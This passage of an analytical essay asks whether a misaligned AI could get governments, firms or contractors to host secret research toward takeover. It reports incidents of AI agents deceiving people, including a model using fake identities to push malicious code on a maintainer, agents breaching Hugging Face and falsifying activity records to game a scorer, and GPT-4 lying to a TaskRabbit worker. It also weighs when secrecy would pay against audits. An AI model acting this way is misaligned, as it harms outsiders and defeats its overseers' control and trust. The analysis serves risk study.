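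Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push this much further. A firm that insists on human decisions will be slower than rivals that let AI decide, so even reluctant firms may give up control. Growiec and Prettner think this pressure is perhaps strongest in the armed forces. If they are right, a misaligned AI would have little reason to recruit a host in secret. It could make itself useful and wait for people to give it laboratories and data centres, as the AI in *AI 2027* does.

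But a laboratory openly granted to an AI has an owner, who can audit the work and switch the AI off. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg, 2026) describes an AI agent that chose measurements for a chemistry laboratory, interpreted the results and flagged failed experiments. People set the campaign's limits, and any operation that changed the equipment's state needed authorisation and left an auditable record. Chemists then confirmed the agent's interpretations of the data. In Anthropic's protein project, the operator set a time limit and a computing budget of $10,000 or $50,000 per campaign, and restricted which internet domains the AI could reach.

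Controls like these would make it hard for an AI to study something its owner had forbidden, or to carry on after the owner replaced it with a newer model. They are less effective at revealing what an AI is trying to achieve. For instance, OpenAI's automatic check at Ginkgo confirmed that the robots could physically carry out each experiment, but didn't examine why GPT-5 proposed it. An AI with hidden aims could choose experiments that served both its owner and itself, and all of them might pass inspection.

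As before, the AI's overall chance of winning is (1 − *d*) × *q*, where *d* is the risk of exposure and *q* is the chance of winning after a build-up. Suppose, for illustration, that an openly granted laboratory gives it *d* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.4, for an overall chance of 20%. A secret host has much less equipment, so suppose *q* is only 0.1 there. With the same risk of exposure, the overall chance is 5%, so the AI would do better to stay in the open laboratory.

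Now suppose that stricter audits raise the risk of exposure in the open laboratory to 0.9. The AI's chance there falls to 4%, slightly below its 5% chance with the secret host. Better audits could therefore push an AI towards secrecy, but they would still be well worth having because they would cut its best chance from 20% to 5%.

A secret host therefore makes most sense for an AI whose owner watches it closely or is about to shut it down, like Agent-4 in the AI Futures Project's 2026 story. Such an AI would have to start its secret programme with few resources and with people already looking for it.

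### If the limit is weak, and if it is strong

If simulation can replace most experiments and existing robots can do the rest, the physical limit is weak. An AI would then need no host, and customs officers and suppliers would have little to find. Preventing a takeover would depend on giving the AI acceptable aims and controlling the computers it runs on.

If the limit is strong, the AI needs a host for years, and the risk of exposure adds up over that time. If the chance of exposure were 3% each month, an invented figure, a programme would have an 83% chance of staying hidden for six months, 48% for two years and 16% for five years. A strong limit would also help the AI in one way, because rivals would need years to copy whatever it had built. The AI needs a long lead like this to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but it would have to stay hidden long enough to build that lead.

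Secret hosts are most worrying in the intermediate case, where an AI needs a laboratory but could get what it needs from a small one within months. Protein design is moving in this direction, because an AI can now do the design work in a day or two and contract laboratories can do the rest. But a protein that binds its target is very far from giving an AI a decisive advantage. If the AI also needed something that only factories could supply in large numbers, it would again have to hide a large programme for years.

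## What have AI systems done so far to get people and organisations to act for them?

In all the published scenarios, the AI gets people to do something it cannot do itself. Real systems have done this since at least 2023, mostly in small tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes a well-known test by the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI systems can do. GPT-4 needed help with a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

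Researchers had given GPT-4 its goal and carried out some of the steps for it, so the test is poor evidence about what GPT-4 would have done unprompted. The test does suggest that hiring a stranger for a small job is easy.

### Paying people and persuading them

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, began letting Claude run small shops in offices. In the first trial of *Project Vend* (2025), Claude chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs staff to fill the shelves for an hourly fee. It lost money over about a month, partly because customers talked it into discounts. Newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money later that year, but Claude still made mistakes as an employer. When a member of staff reported thefts, it offered them a security job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage.

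Those models were much weaker than the ones available in late 2026, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what an AI shopkeeper would do now. The people's behaviour is more informative. They knew an AI was running the shop, and they bought from it, worked for it and teased it without much fuss. But everyone involved also knew it was an experiment, and Andon Labs could end it at any time.

To get people to do more than stack shelves, an AI would have to be persuasive. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2025), people took an online quiz while either a person or Claude argued for a particular answer. The quiz-takers went along with Claude 7.6 percentage points more often, even though the human persuaders earned bonuses when they succeeded. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on political opinions,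 with nearly 77,000 people and 19 models, and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Winning over a ministry is much harder than gaining a 7.6-point advantage in a short conversation about a quiz. But an AI could approach many possible hosts and would need only one to agree. If it wrote to 5,000 firms and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is more than 99%. If one firm in 100 reported the approach, though, there would also be about 50 reports, so asking widely is a bad way to stay hidden.

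### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI tried to deceive strangers without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could hack. It asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. The models had internet access, and their developers' usual filters against cyberattacks were off.

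AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of this task. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 went outside the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

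In the worst run, after failing to solve the task as intended, Mythos 5 found a public software project that it thought a machine in the test network relied on. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change containing malicious code, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Mythos 5 also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them or their AI coding assistants to run the code.

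The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but concluded that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour.

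Part of the cause was a mistake in the instructions, which in some runs ruled out the intended solution and made the task very difficult or impossible to solve within the rules. AISI points out that this can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions. Nobody had told it not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought a model with safety training would need to be told.

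Mythos 5 might also have thought the people were part of the simulation. During the run it called them "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident with a simulated internet. An AI on a long task periodically writes itself a summary of its work. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue from there.

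Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers instead stopped and asked it about the situation, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack had a much larger effect, but it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

The researchers also compiled 15 kinds of argument that Mythos 5 used to justify itself and that they considered clearly invalid. For instance, it noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and concluded that the maintainer was an AI, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. All 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, a view that allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning". They think the motive was probably to finish the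 task, but admit that this is hard to establish, since most of their evidence comes from the model's own words.

They then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the behaviour was limited to one incident. In each challenge, an agent could try to reach its target by attacking an outsider.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
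|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

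GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 stopped only when it could not open an account and may go further once it can. The newer Anthropic models look far better than Mythos 5, but they also recognise more often that someone may be testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at spotting the test. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

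All this evidence comes from hacking challenges, in which the model is told to break into systems. A model that deceives a programmer during such a challenge might not deceive a supplier when its job is to manage a laboratory's budget, and nobody has published a comparable test of that situation.

### A message board for 1,200 agents

The other large incident of July 2026 began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. ExploitGym was not meant to include impossible tasks, but the ExploitGym paper estimates that about 30–40% of the programs may be impossible to break into through the specified flaw.

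Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

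It started on 8 July with an agent whose task was impossible. The agents all had access to the same internal store of software, and this one realised that it could leave a request for help there. Within hours, more than 50 others were posting too. They soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, which they could have submitted for full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly expected OpenAI's scoring system to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the following days trying to fool that check.

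The effort became surprisingly organised. The agent that had founded the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. This second agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. The agents developed mailboxes, rules for vetoing one another's plans and, after a case of mistaken identity, a way to sign messages. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents near the end of their budgets and pressing them to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' own tasks but would give the others information.

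They also took resources from outsiders. Early on, they took over a computing environment that someone had rented from a cloud company, and used it to reach the internet more easily. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. On 11 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for records of other attempts at such tests, which might reveal how the scoring worked.

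Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined it. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. At least one refused to take part and called it malicious, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation*. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

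The agents mostly dealt with computers and one another rather than with people, though some asked for access to private datasets and a few obtained it. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the worst examples of deception was a malicious code change with a misleading description. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own activity, and about 7% of the records in the investigators' dataset contain a falsified entry. The falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was always to fool the scoring system.

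Nevertheless, OpenAI supplied computing power for several days to hundreds of agents that were working on projects it had not authorised. Karnofsky's suggestion that an AI company could unknowingly house a headquarters therefore seems less far-fetched than it did in 2022. Depending on OpenAI also made the group fragile. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the central coordinators the investigators had identified, and the attack lost much of its momentum.

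However, such a group could form again after its messages were erased. An earlier set of agents had used the same software store as a message board in June, until their traffic caused an outage on 4 July. Two days later, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. By the evening of 8 July, new agents had built another board. They didn't need a plan from the earlier agents, because similar models with similar impossible tasks looked for help in the same place.

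The investigation has large gaps. It stopped at 13 July, although OpenAI says that agents had used such boards during training since May and compromised more of its own systems after 13 July. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased model that the investigators could not question. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and one reader in the online discussion complained of "extremely restrictive terms".

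It is hard to tell how common such incidents are. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude, during hacking tests, was on the real internet although its instructions said it was in a simulation. Anthropic then searched a large collection of its own transcripts for more. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access and found no other cases as serious. This suggests that serious cases are rare, at least among transcripts that such a search would pick up.

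### How long can they keep going?

The agents at OpenAI kept up their project for days, but running a laboratory or a firm takes years. METR usually measures sustained work by time horizon. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert would need for it. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in half of its attempts. The time horizon therefore measures how much work the model can handle, which the model may finish much sooner than a person would.

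The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, so METR had to develop harder ones. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

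Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days. A small laboratory with ten staff, each working 2,000 hours a year, would do 40,000 hours of work in two years, or about 1,500 times as much. If the trend continued, time horizons would reach that length in a little over three years.

This comparison could mislead in either direction. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and each has an answer that can be checked. A laboratory manager has to decide what to work on, keep staff from leaving and notice when a supplier is lying, often without learning for months whether a decision was right. Completing half its tasks would also be a poor record for an organisation that must avoid serious mistakes in front of an auditor.

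However, no single worker needs to do all 40,000 hours of work. Human organisations divide work up, and so did the agents at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The handover from the board's founder to an agent with a bigger budget is a small example of how a project can outlast the AI that started it. But the agents also overwrote one another's work and argued about it, and one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. They were looking for a general way to fool the scoring system and had not found one by 13 July.

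### Early signs, or just a stubborn attempt to pass a test?

Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, gives the more alarming interpretation in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra had expected to find a few agents that had separately broken out of their test environments. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case of cheating was a single agent editing a test to make it pass. Compared with that, Cotra wrote, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

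Cotra expects that by about February 2027, agents will be able to keep a group of copies running inside an AI company without permission. Such a group could recruit newer and stronger models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company gave AI more of its work, the group could come to control the development of future systems. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those systems too.

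In Cotra's account and the early part of *AI 2027*, the host is the developer. The group would need an outside host only if it needed something an AI company lacks, such as a chemistry laboratory, or expected the company to discover it.

Both AISI and Järviniemi and colleagues favour a narrower explanation of the behaviour in the British test, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. This explanation also fits the attack on Hugging Face fairly well, because the agents were trying to get a passing score and treated the scoring system as an obstacle. Cotra agrees that the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky or to "play the long game". They wrote their plans on a board that investigators could later read, and they didn't seem to mind that others might see their reasoning.

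The sacrifices are the hardest part of the Hugging Face incident to explain in this way. An agent that cared only about its own score would not give up its chance of passing to help strangers. Some of the agents that did so thought the scoring system would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. One reasoned that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Others helped when they had nothing to gain. This could be a habit from training, since a researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations. A habit of helping other AIs would be useful to a secret programme whatever its origin.

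*Lessons from a Chimp* finds three claims in talk of AI scheming: that AI systems act on their own initiative, that they use subterfuge, and that they have lasting goals that differ from people's. In both incidents, AI systems acted on their own initiative in ways nobody had asked for. Both also involved subterfuge, against a human maintainer in one case and mainly against a scoring system in the other. Neither shows a lasting goal that differs from people's. The agents were trying to pass a test that people had given them. They used methods those people would have rejected, but they had no evident use for power once the test was over.

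No public case shows an AI building up research capacity for long-term aims of its own. The message board comes closest, with coordinators, shared tools, computing power taken from outsiders and projects that continued after individual agents had stopped. But all of its research was about passing ExploitGym, and it had no laboratory, equipment or human staff.

An agent's lack of a long-term goal is reassuring only while its tasks are short. An agent that will do almost anything to finish a three-day test has no motive to continue once the test ends. But if a company told the same kind of agent to make a laboratory succeed over five years, the agent would have a reason to gather money, staff and equipment throughout that time, and perhaps to hide anything that might make the company stop it. The goal itself would not be suspicious, because the company set it, so an auditor would have to look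 at how the agent was pursuing it.

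## Would a government, firm or contractor do the work, knowingly or not?

No AI is known to have run a laboratory without its host's knowledge. But many people have obtained an institution's money, staff or legal standing under false pretences, and their cases are the best available evidence of how a host might behave. Because we only hear about deceptions that someone exposed, we can learn from these cases how hosts were fooled and what ended the deception, but not how often such attempts succeed.

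### Argentina's secret fusion laboratory

In August 1948 Ronald Richter, an obscure Austrian physicist, met Argentina's president, Juan Perón, and promised him unlimited energy from nuclear fusion. Nobody had made fusion work as a power source, and Perón was a soldier with no training in physics. Perón later said that Richter had explained "all the secrets of nuclear physics" to him in half an hour. Richter put the cost at $6 million, according to Hurtado and Souza's *Los inicios de la física experimental* (2019). In June 1949 the government decided to build him a laboratory on Huemul, an island in a Patagonian lake.

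Perón had his own reasons to accept. In 1947 an American magazine had accused Argentina of starting a military nuclear programme, and the government had dropped its plans for atomic research under foreign pressure. Richter was now offering a technology that even the great powers lacked. Perón also hoped to profit from it. According to *ATOM POWER IN INDUSTRY*, a 1951 newspaper report in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, he told reporters, "It must be understood that this is business," and promised to supply Argentina first and then see what he could do for other countries.

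Few people around Perón could have warned him. More than 1,000 professors had resigned or lost their jobs in a purge after his election, and the government was on bad terms with many of the physicists who remained. Perón founded an atomic energy commission in 1950 and put himself in charge of it. Enrique Gaviola, one of the country's leading physicists, offered in a letter to advise the commission, but Hurtado and Souza found no sign that anyone replied.

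Richter exploited the government's fear of spies. After a fire damaged his first laboratory, he blamed saboteurs and demanded a more protected site, then travelled abroad as an implied threat to leave. Once he was on the island, no other physicist could check his work. In February 1951 he declared that he had achieved fusion. A technician suspected that a tilted photographic plate had caused the reading, but Richter refused to repeat the experiment and had the reactor taken apart.

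Perón ended the secrecy because he wanted the credit. On 24 March 1951 he announced the success to the world, but foreign scientists didn't believe him. Time's *Energy of the Pampas* reported that they were calling it "the baloney bomb" and that few American physicists had heard of Richter. Their scorn had little effect on the Argentine government, and the project continued for another 20 months.

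Richter's project was stopped only after two officials came to doubt it. Colonel Enrique González, who administered the project, had heard unfavourable opinions from Argentine physicists, and in February 1952 he told Perón to choose between him and Richter. Perón chose Richter. But González's successor, a navy captain, soon had doubts too and persuaded Perón to order a scientific review. José Balseiro, a young physicist, came home from Manchester to take part. When the reviewers visited the island in September, Richter's radiation detectors reacted to every electric discharge, even with no fuel in the machine, while the reviewers' own detectors showed little activity.

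Two more physicists examined the findings and agreed. The government cancelled the project on 22 November 1952, and the soldiers who occupied the site found that many of the instruments weren't connected to anything. Physics Today's *End of a Project* (1953) relayed an unconfirmed report that all 300 workers had lost their jobs. *Proyecto Huemul*, by the international fusion project ITER, puts the cost at close to €250 million in modern money.

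A government funded Richter's secret laboratory for more than three years because of a promise, and kept paying after most of the world's physicists had dismissed it. An AI that delivered real inventions could expect more patience than Richter got. It would also be harder to catch in a review. Balseiro and his colleagues only had to find out whether Richter's machine worked, and it didn't. If an AI's research was sound, reviewers would have to ask what else the laboratory was for, and good results might make them less likely to ask.

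However, Huemul was poorly hidden. Its construction caused a national shortage of bricks and cement, and the president held a press conference about it. Politicians who pay for a technological triumph usually want people to know about it, so they are poorly suited to sponsoring a programme that has to stay secret for years.

### The fund that replaced its auditors

Unlike Perón, who wanted what Richter was promising, some of the people at the top of 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund, were helping to steal from it. Malaysia created the fund in 2009 to invest in energy and property, and the prime minister, Najib Razak, chaired its board of advisers. American prosecutors say that officials and their associates took more than $4.5 billion from it by 2015. Jho Low, the financier at the centre of the scheme, held no formal position at the fund.

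The public and the fund's investors believed the money was going into development. Several institutions had a duty to check, and some noticed problems. Two large audit firms stopped working for the fund in its first five years, and a third approved later accounts. Compliance staff at Goldman Sachs, which raised $6.5 billion for the fund by selling bonds, refused to accept Low as a private client. They also asked whether he was involved in the bond sales, but accepted denials from colleagues, two of whom were conspiring with him.

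Journalists used leaked documents to expose the scheme in 2015. Najib responded by removing the attorney general and a deputy prime minister who had criticised his handling of the affair. Malaysian prosecutors charged him only after he lost the 2018 election, and a court convicted him two years later.

Auditors and compliance officers offer little protection if the people they report to want the scheme to continue. A misaligned AI that had won over a minister could benefit from this weakness, and a corrupt minister would not need to know who ultimately gained. But Low's accomplices stole money, which they could move abroad and spend, whereas a laboratory stays where it is and needs staff every day, most of whom would get nothing from the corruption.

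### What would a small state want from an AI?

Many governments now want their own AI. *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts government-backed projects that aim to make a country less dependent on foreign AI. The count rose from one in January 2023 to 184, in 67 countries, by mid-2026. The ten countries that joined the list in the first half of 2026, including Nepal, Ghana and Papua New Guinea, all have lower- or middle-income economies. About 80% of the new projects were for infrastructure such as data centres.

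Their motives resemble Perón's. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a summary of a June 2026 workshop by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, reports that governments worry most about depending on American and Chinese companies and tend to regard rogue AI agents as a remote problem. When the United States blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, foreign reactions focused on the American "kill switch", although the episode had also drawn attention to what the model could do. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 story, the escaped Agent-4 writes to dozens of governments and appeals to their resentment of this dependence.

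Small states also have few people who could check such an offer. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance notes that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. According to CNAS, most national models whose origins are public are adapted from foreign ones. A government in this position might be unable to tell whether a model had hidden aims, or whether a research plan it proposed made sense.

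The shortage of expertise would also hinder the AI, because a state that struggles to finish a data centre would struggle to build an advanced laboratory. Most such states would have to import the chips, the instruments and some of the specialists, and the exporting countries would know about it. Larger powers have long watched small states for signs of dangerous ambitions. In 1947, for example, Argentina came under foreign pressure over plans that had barely begun.

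A government that knew it was dealing with a misaligned AI would have a further reason to refuse. If the AI promised it a share of power after a takeover, as in Lukas Gloor's example, the government could not enforce the promise once the AI had won, and it would know that the AI had already deceived its developers. If larger states found out before the takeover, they could sanction or attack the country. A ruler who expected to lose power anyway might still take the risk. But most governments would see the offer as a poor one, so a state seems more likely to host the AI unknowingly than knowingly.

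### A sect that owned companies

Firms can sign contracts, own buildings and employ scientists without a politician's permission. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, used companies in this way to prepare for mass murder. It gained legal recognition as a religious organisation in 1989, which brought tax advantages and made the authorities more reluctant to investigate it. Its businesses, which included computer shops and trading companies, earned money and bought supplies from sellers who took them for ordinary customers.

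The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo recruited science graduates, bought a sheep station in Australia, and gained a large following in Russia, where it cultivated contacts with officials. There were many reasons to suspect it. A lawyer who was fighting the sect disappeared with his family in 1989. After its 1994 attack in the city of Matsumoto killed eight people, police first suspected an innocent resident. They were preparing to raid the sect when it attacked the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The raids began two days later.

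Aum's suppliers were unwitting, but many of its own members knew a great deal and stayed silent out of faith or fear. An AI that hired ordinary scientists could not count on faith or fear to keep them quiet. Aum hoped to bring down the Japanese state, and it had money, legal standing, laboratories and several years in which the police did little. It committed terrible crimes but never came close to taking power. Access to an institution's resources is therefore far from sufficient for a decisive strategic advantage.

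### Hired through a screen

North Korea's remote workers are the closest human parallel to an AI employee. For years, North Korean programmers have taken jobs at Western companies under other people's names, and their pay has gone to the government. The employers believe they have hired someone local. They communicate with the worker online and judge the worker's output, much as they would with an AI agent.

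The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a scheme that ran from about 2021 to October 2024. Remote IT workers used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, many of them among the 500 largest in the United States. People in America received the employers' laptops at home, in what are known as laptop farms, and gave the workers remote access. The organisers also created companies with no staff or operations, whose bank accounts took in millions of dollars.

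One of the employers was a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. Over about ten weeks in 2024, an overseas member of the scheme used the contractor's laptop to access files containing export-controlled technical data.

Other cases are similar. A Ukrainian man sold stolen identities to the workers, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. The security news site CyberScoop reported that a contractor supplied the workers to American firms, and Greig (2026) covered the latest arrests in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*.

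| Case | Companies | Money | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two organisers in New Jersey | More than 100 | More than $5 million for North Korea | 108 and 92 months in prison | Justice Department |
| Seller of stolen identities, from Kyiv | 40 | More than $1.4 million forfeited | 60 months in prison | Justice Department |
| Contractor in New York and alleged accomplices | 64 | Nearly $950,000 in salaries | The contractor pleaded guilty and had to forfeit $89,000 | CyberScoop |
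| Two Americans arrested in 2026 | About 70 | More than $3 million | Charged | Greig |

The salaries in the New York case averaged only about $15,000 per company, so many of the jobs probably did not last long. The scheme still continued, because a worker who lost one job could apply for another. One employer's suspicions would rarely have threatened the rest of the scheme unless that employer told investigators.

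Investigators have made progress against the helpers. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* lists eight sentences in five months for Americans who ran laptop farms. In September 2026 federal agents searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. But researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived, according to iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers*. Eight people charged in the New Jersey case were still at large when the two organisers went to prison.

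These cases suggest that an AI might pass for a human employee even at a careful company. But even though the North Koreans worked remotely, they needed Americans with addresses and bank accounts, and those are the people the courts convicted. An AI posing as a person would need similar helpers, any of whom could make a mistake or talk to the police. An AI that worked openly as an AI wouldn't need a false identity, but its employer would then know what to monitor.

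The workers mostly obtained salaries and data, and nobody gave them control of a factory or a research department. But a 2022 American government advisory, cited by the Justice Department, estimated that such workers together earned hundreds of millions of dollars a year, partly for bodies involved in North Korea's weapons programmes. North Korea already had sites, scientists and an army to spend the money on, whereas an AI with the same income would still have to find someone to host its laboratory.

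### How much would a firm notice?

A firm with a real laboratory gives people many more chances to notice a problem than one that exists only on paper. Banks ask where its money comes from, auditors examine its accounts, and managers compare the results with the budget. They look mainly for theft, waste and legal trouble, so they might see nothing wrong with a solvent company whose experiments served a second purpose.

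Employees can more easily recognise such a purpose because they handle the materials and see what the experiments do. They also have less to gain from silence than Low's accomplices or Aum's believers. But people often explain away strange instructions from an employer that pays them on time, especially if they have signed confidentiality agreements and know that rivals would like to copy the work.

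Commercial pressure would also make a long secret programme hard to sustain. Investors expect a product, and a firm that spends years on unexplained research will have to account for it. An AI could avoid this by making the firm profitable, but it would then have to run a successful business and a secret programme with the same staff and equipment, and if either failed, the other could fail too.

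### Contractors and small pieces of work

Contractors know less about the whole project than a firm's own employees do. In Anthropic's protein project, two outside laboratories made and tested designs without having to know how the AI had chosen them. Some of the engineering companies that made parts for Project Babylon, Iraq's attempt to build a giant gun, believed they were supplying the oil industry. A contractor usually has a specification, a deadline and a paying customer, and may have no business reason to ask for more information.

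A contractor can also hide a worker from a client. The New York man in the table had a company that supplied programmers to American firms for about four years. The client sees a legally real company with an ordinary contract and may leave it to the supplier to check individual workers.

Splitting a project among contractors means each one learns less, but it also gives more people a chance to notice something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single contractor doing the whole job would have a 30% chance of recognising its purpose and reporting it. If 20 contractors shared the job and judged it independently, the total risk of a report would be lower only if each had less than about a 1.8% chance of making one. That could easily be true of contractors who make routine parts or run standard tests, but it is much less likely for those who put the pieces together and see whether they work.

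Contractors are therefore easier to use without their knowledge than governments or firms, but less able to supply everything an AI would need. A programme that relied on them would still need a site where their work came together, and a state or firm would own that site.

### Should an AI be able to run a company?

An AI currently needs a person or an existing organisation to sign contracts or own equipment on its behalf. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a new kind of company that AI systems would run and people would own. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its main purpose would be to make clear who is responsible when one of many interchangeable AI agents causes harm.

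Identifiable people would set up an A-corp and record their ownership in a register. They would give a digital key to an AI manager, which could then issue more limited permissions to other AIs, such as permission to inspect a network without changing it or to spend up to $100. Banks and suppliers would check these credentials before doing business. Anything an AI did with valid credentials would legally be the A-corp's act, and a court could make the A-corp pay for any resulting damage. An AI that wanted to keep its resources would therefore have a reason to obey the law and supervise its subordinates.

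Critics worry that A-corps would give a misaligned AI resources it might otherwise struggle to get. Arbel and colleagues reply that such an AI would seek resources anyway, by less visible means. If it used an A-corp, the authorities could see its assets, confiscate them and dissolve the company. A legal route to its goals would also make rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profited from a stable legal order would have an interest in stopping a rogue one.

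Many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it, so a register of AI-run companies and their owners would help investigators. But the register wouldn't show what an AI intends to do. An AI could run one company lawfully while getting help elsewhere, and suppliers who dealt with AI-run companies every day would find nothing odd about another order from one. Confiscating an AI's property also works only while the state is stronger than the AI.

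It is less clear whether the legal route would reduce the temptation to rebel. In the earlier inequality, A-corps would raise *c*, the value of cooperating permanently, because a law-abiding AI could get more of what it wanted. They would also raise *q*, its chance of winning after a build-up, because it would have more resources. The effect depends on which rises faster. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that *c* might not rise much if the AI's private goals differ from the owner's, because the owner could take the profits as dividends and close the company. They suggest that owners might let a productive AI spend some of the assets on its own goals, as a kind of salary.

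No jurisdiction seems to have created anything like an A-corp. The nearest laws that Arbel and colleagues cite are statutes in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which use software to carry out their members' decisions. They consider an A-corp a modest step from these statutes, and some legal scholars think existing company law already allows software to control a business. By contrast, Delaware requires company directors to be human, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested giving some robots the status of "electronic persons", but the European Union never adopted the idea.

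### Nobody to arrest

Richter had to meet Perón, and Low had to keep his friends in government happy. Investigators could eventually question people who knew them and put some of the participants on trial. An AI has no body, home or childhood friends, and it doesn't fear prison. Arbel and colleagues open with an invented case in which several AI systems break into a defence contractor's network while improving someone's internet connection. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the systems no longer exist and nobody can tell which one decided to break in.

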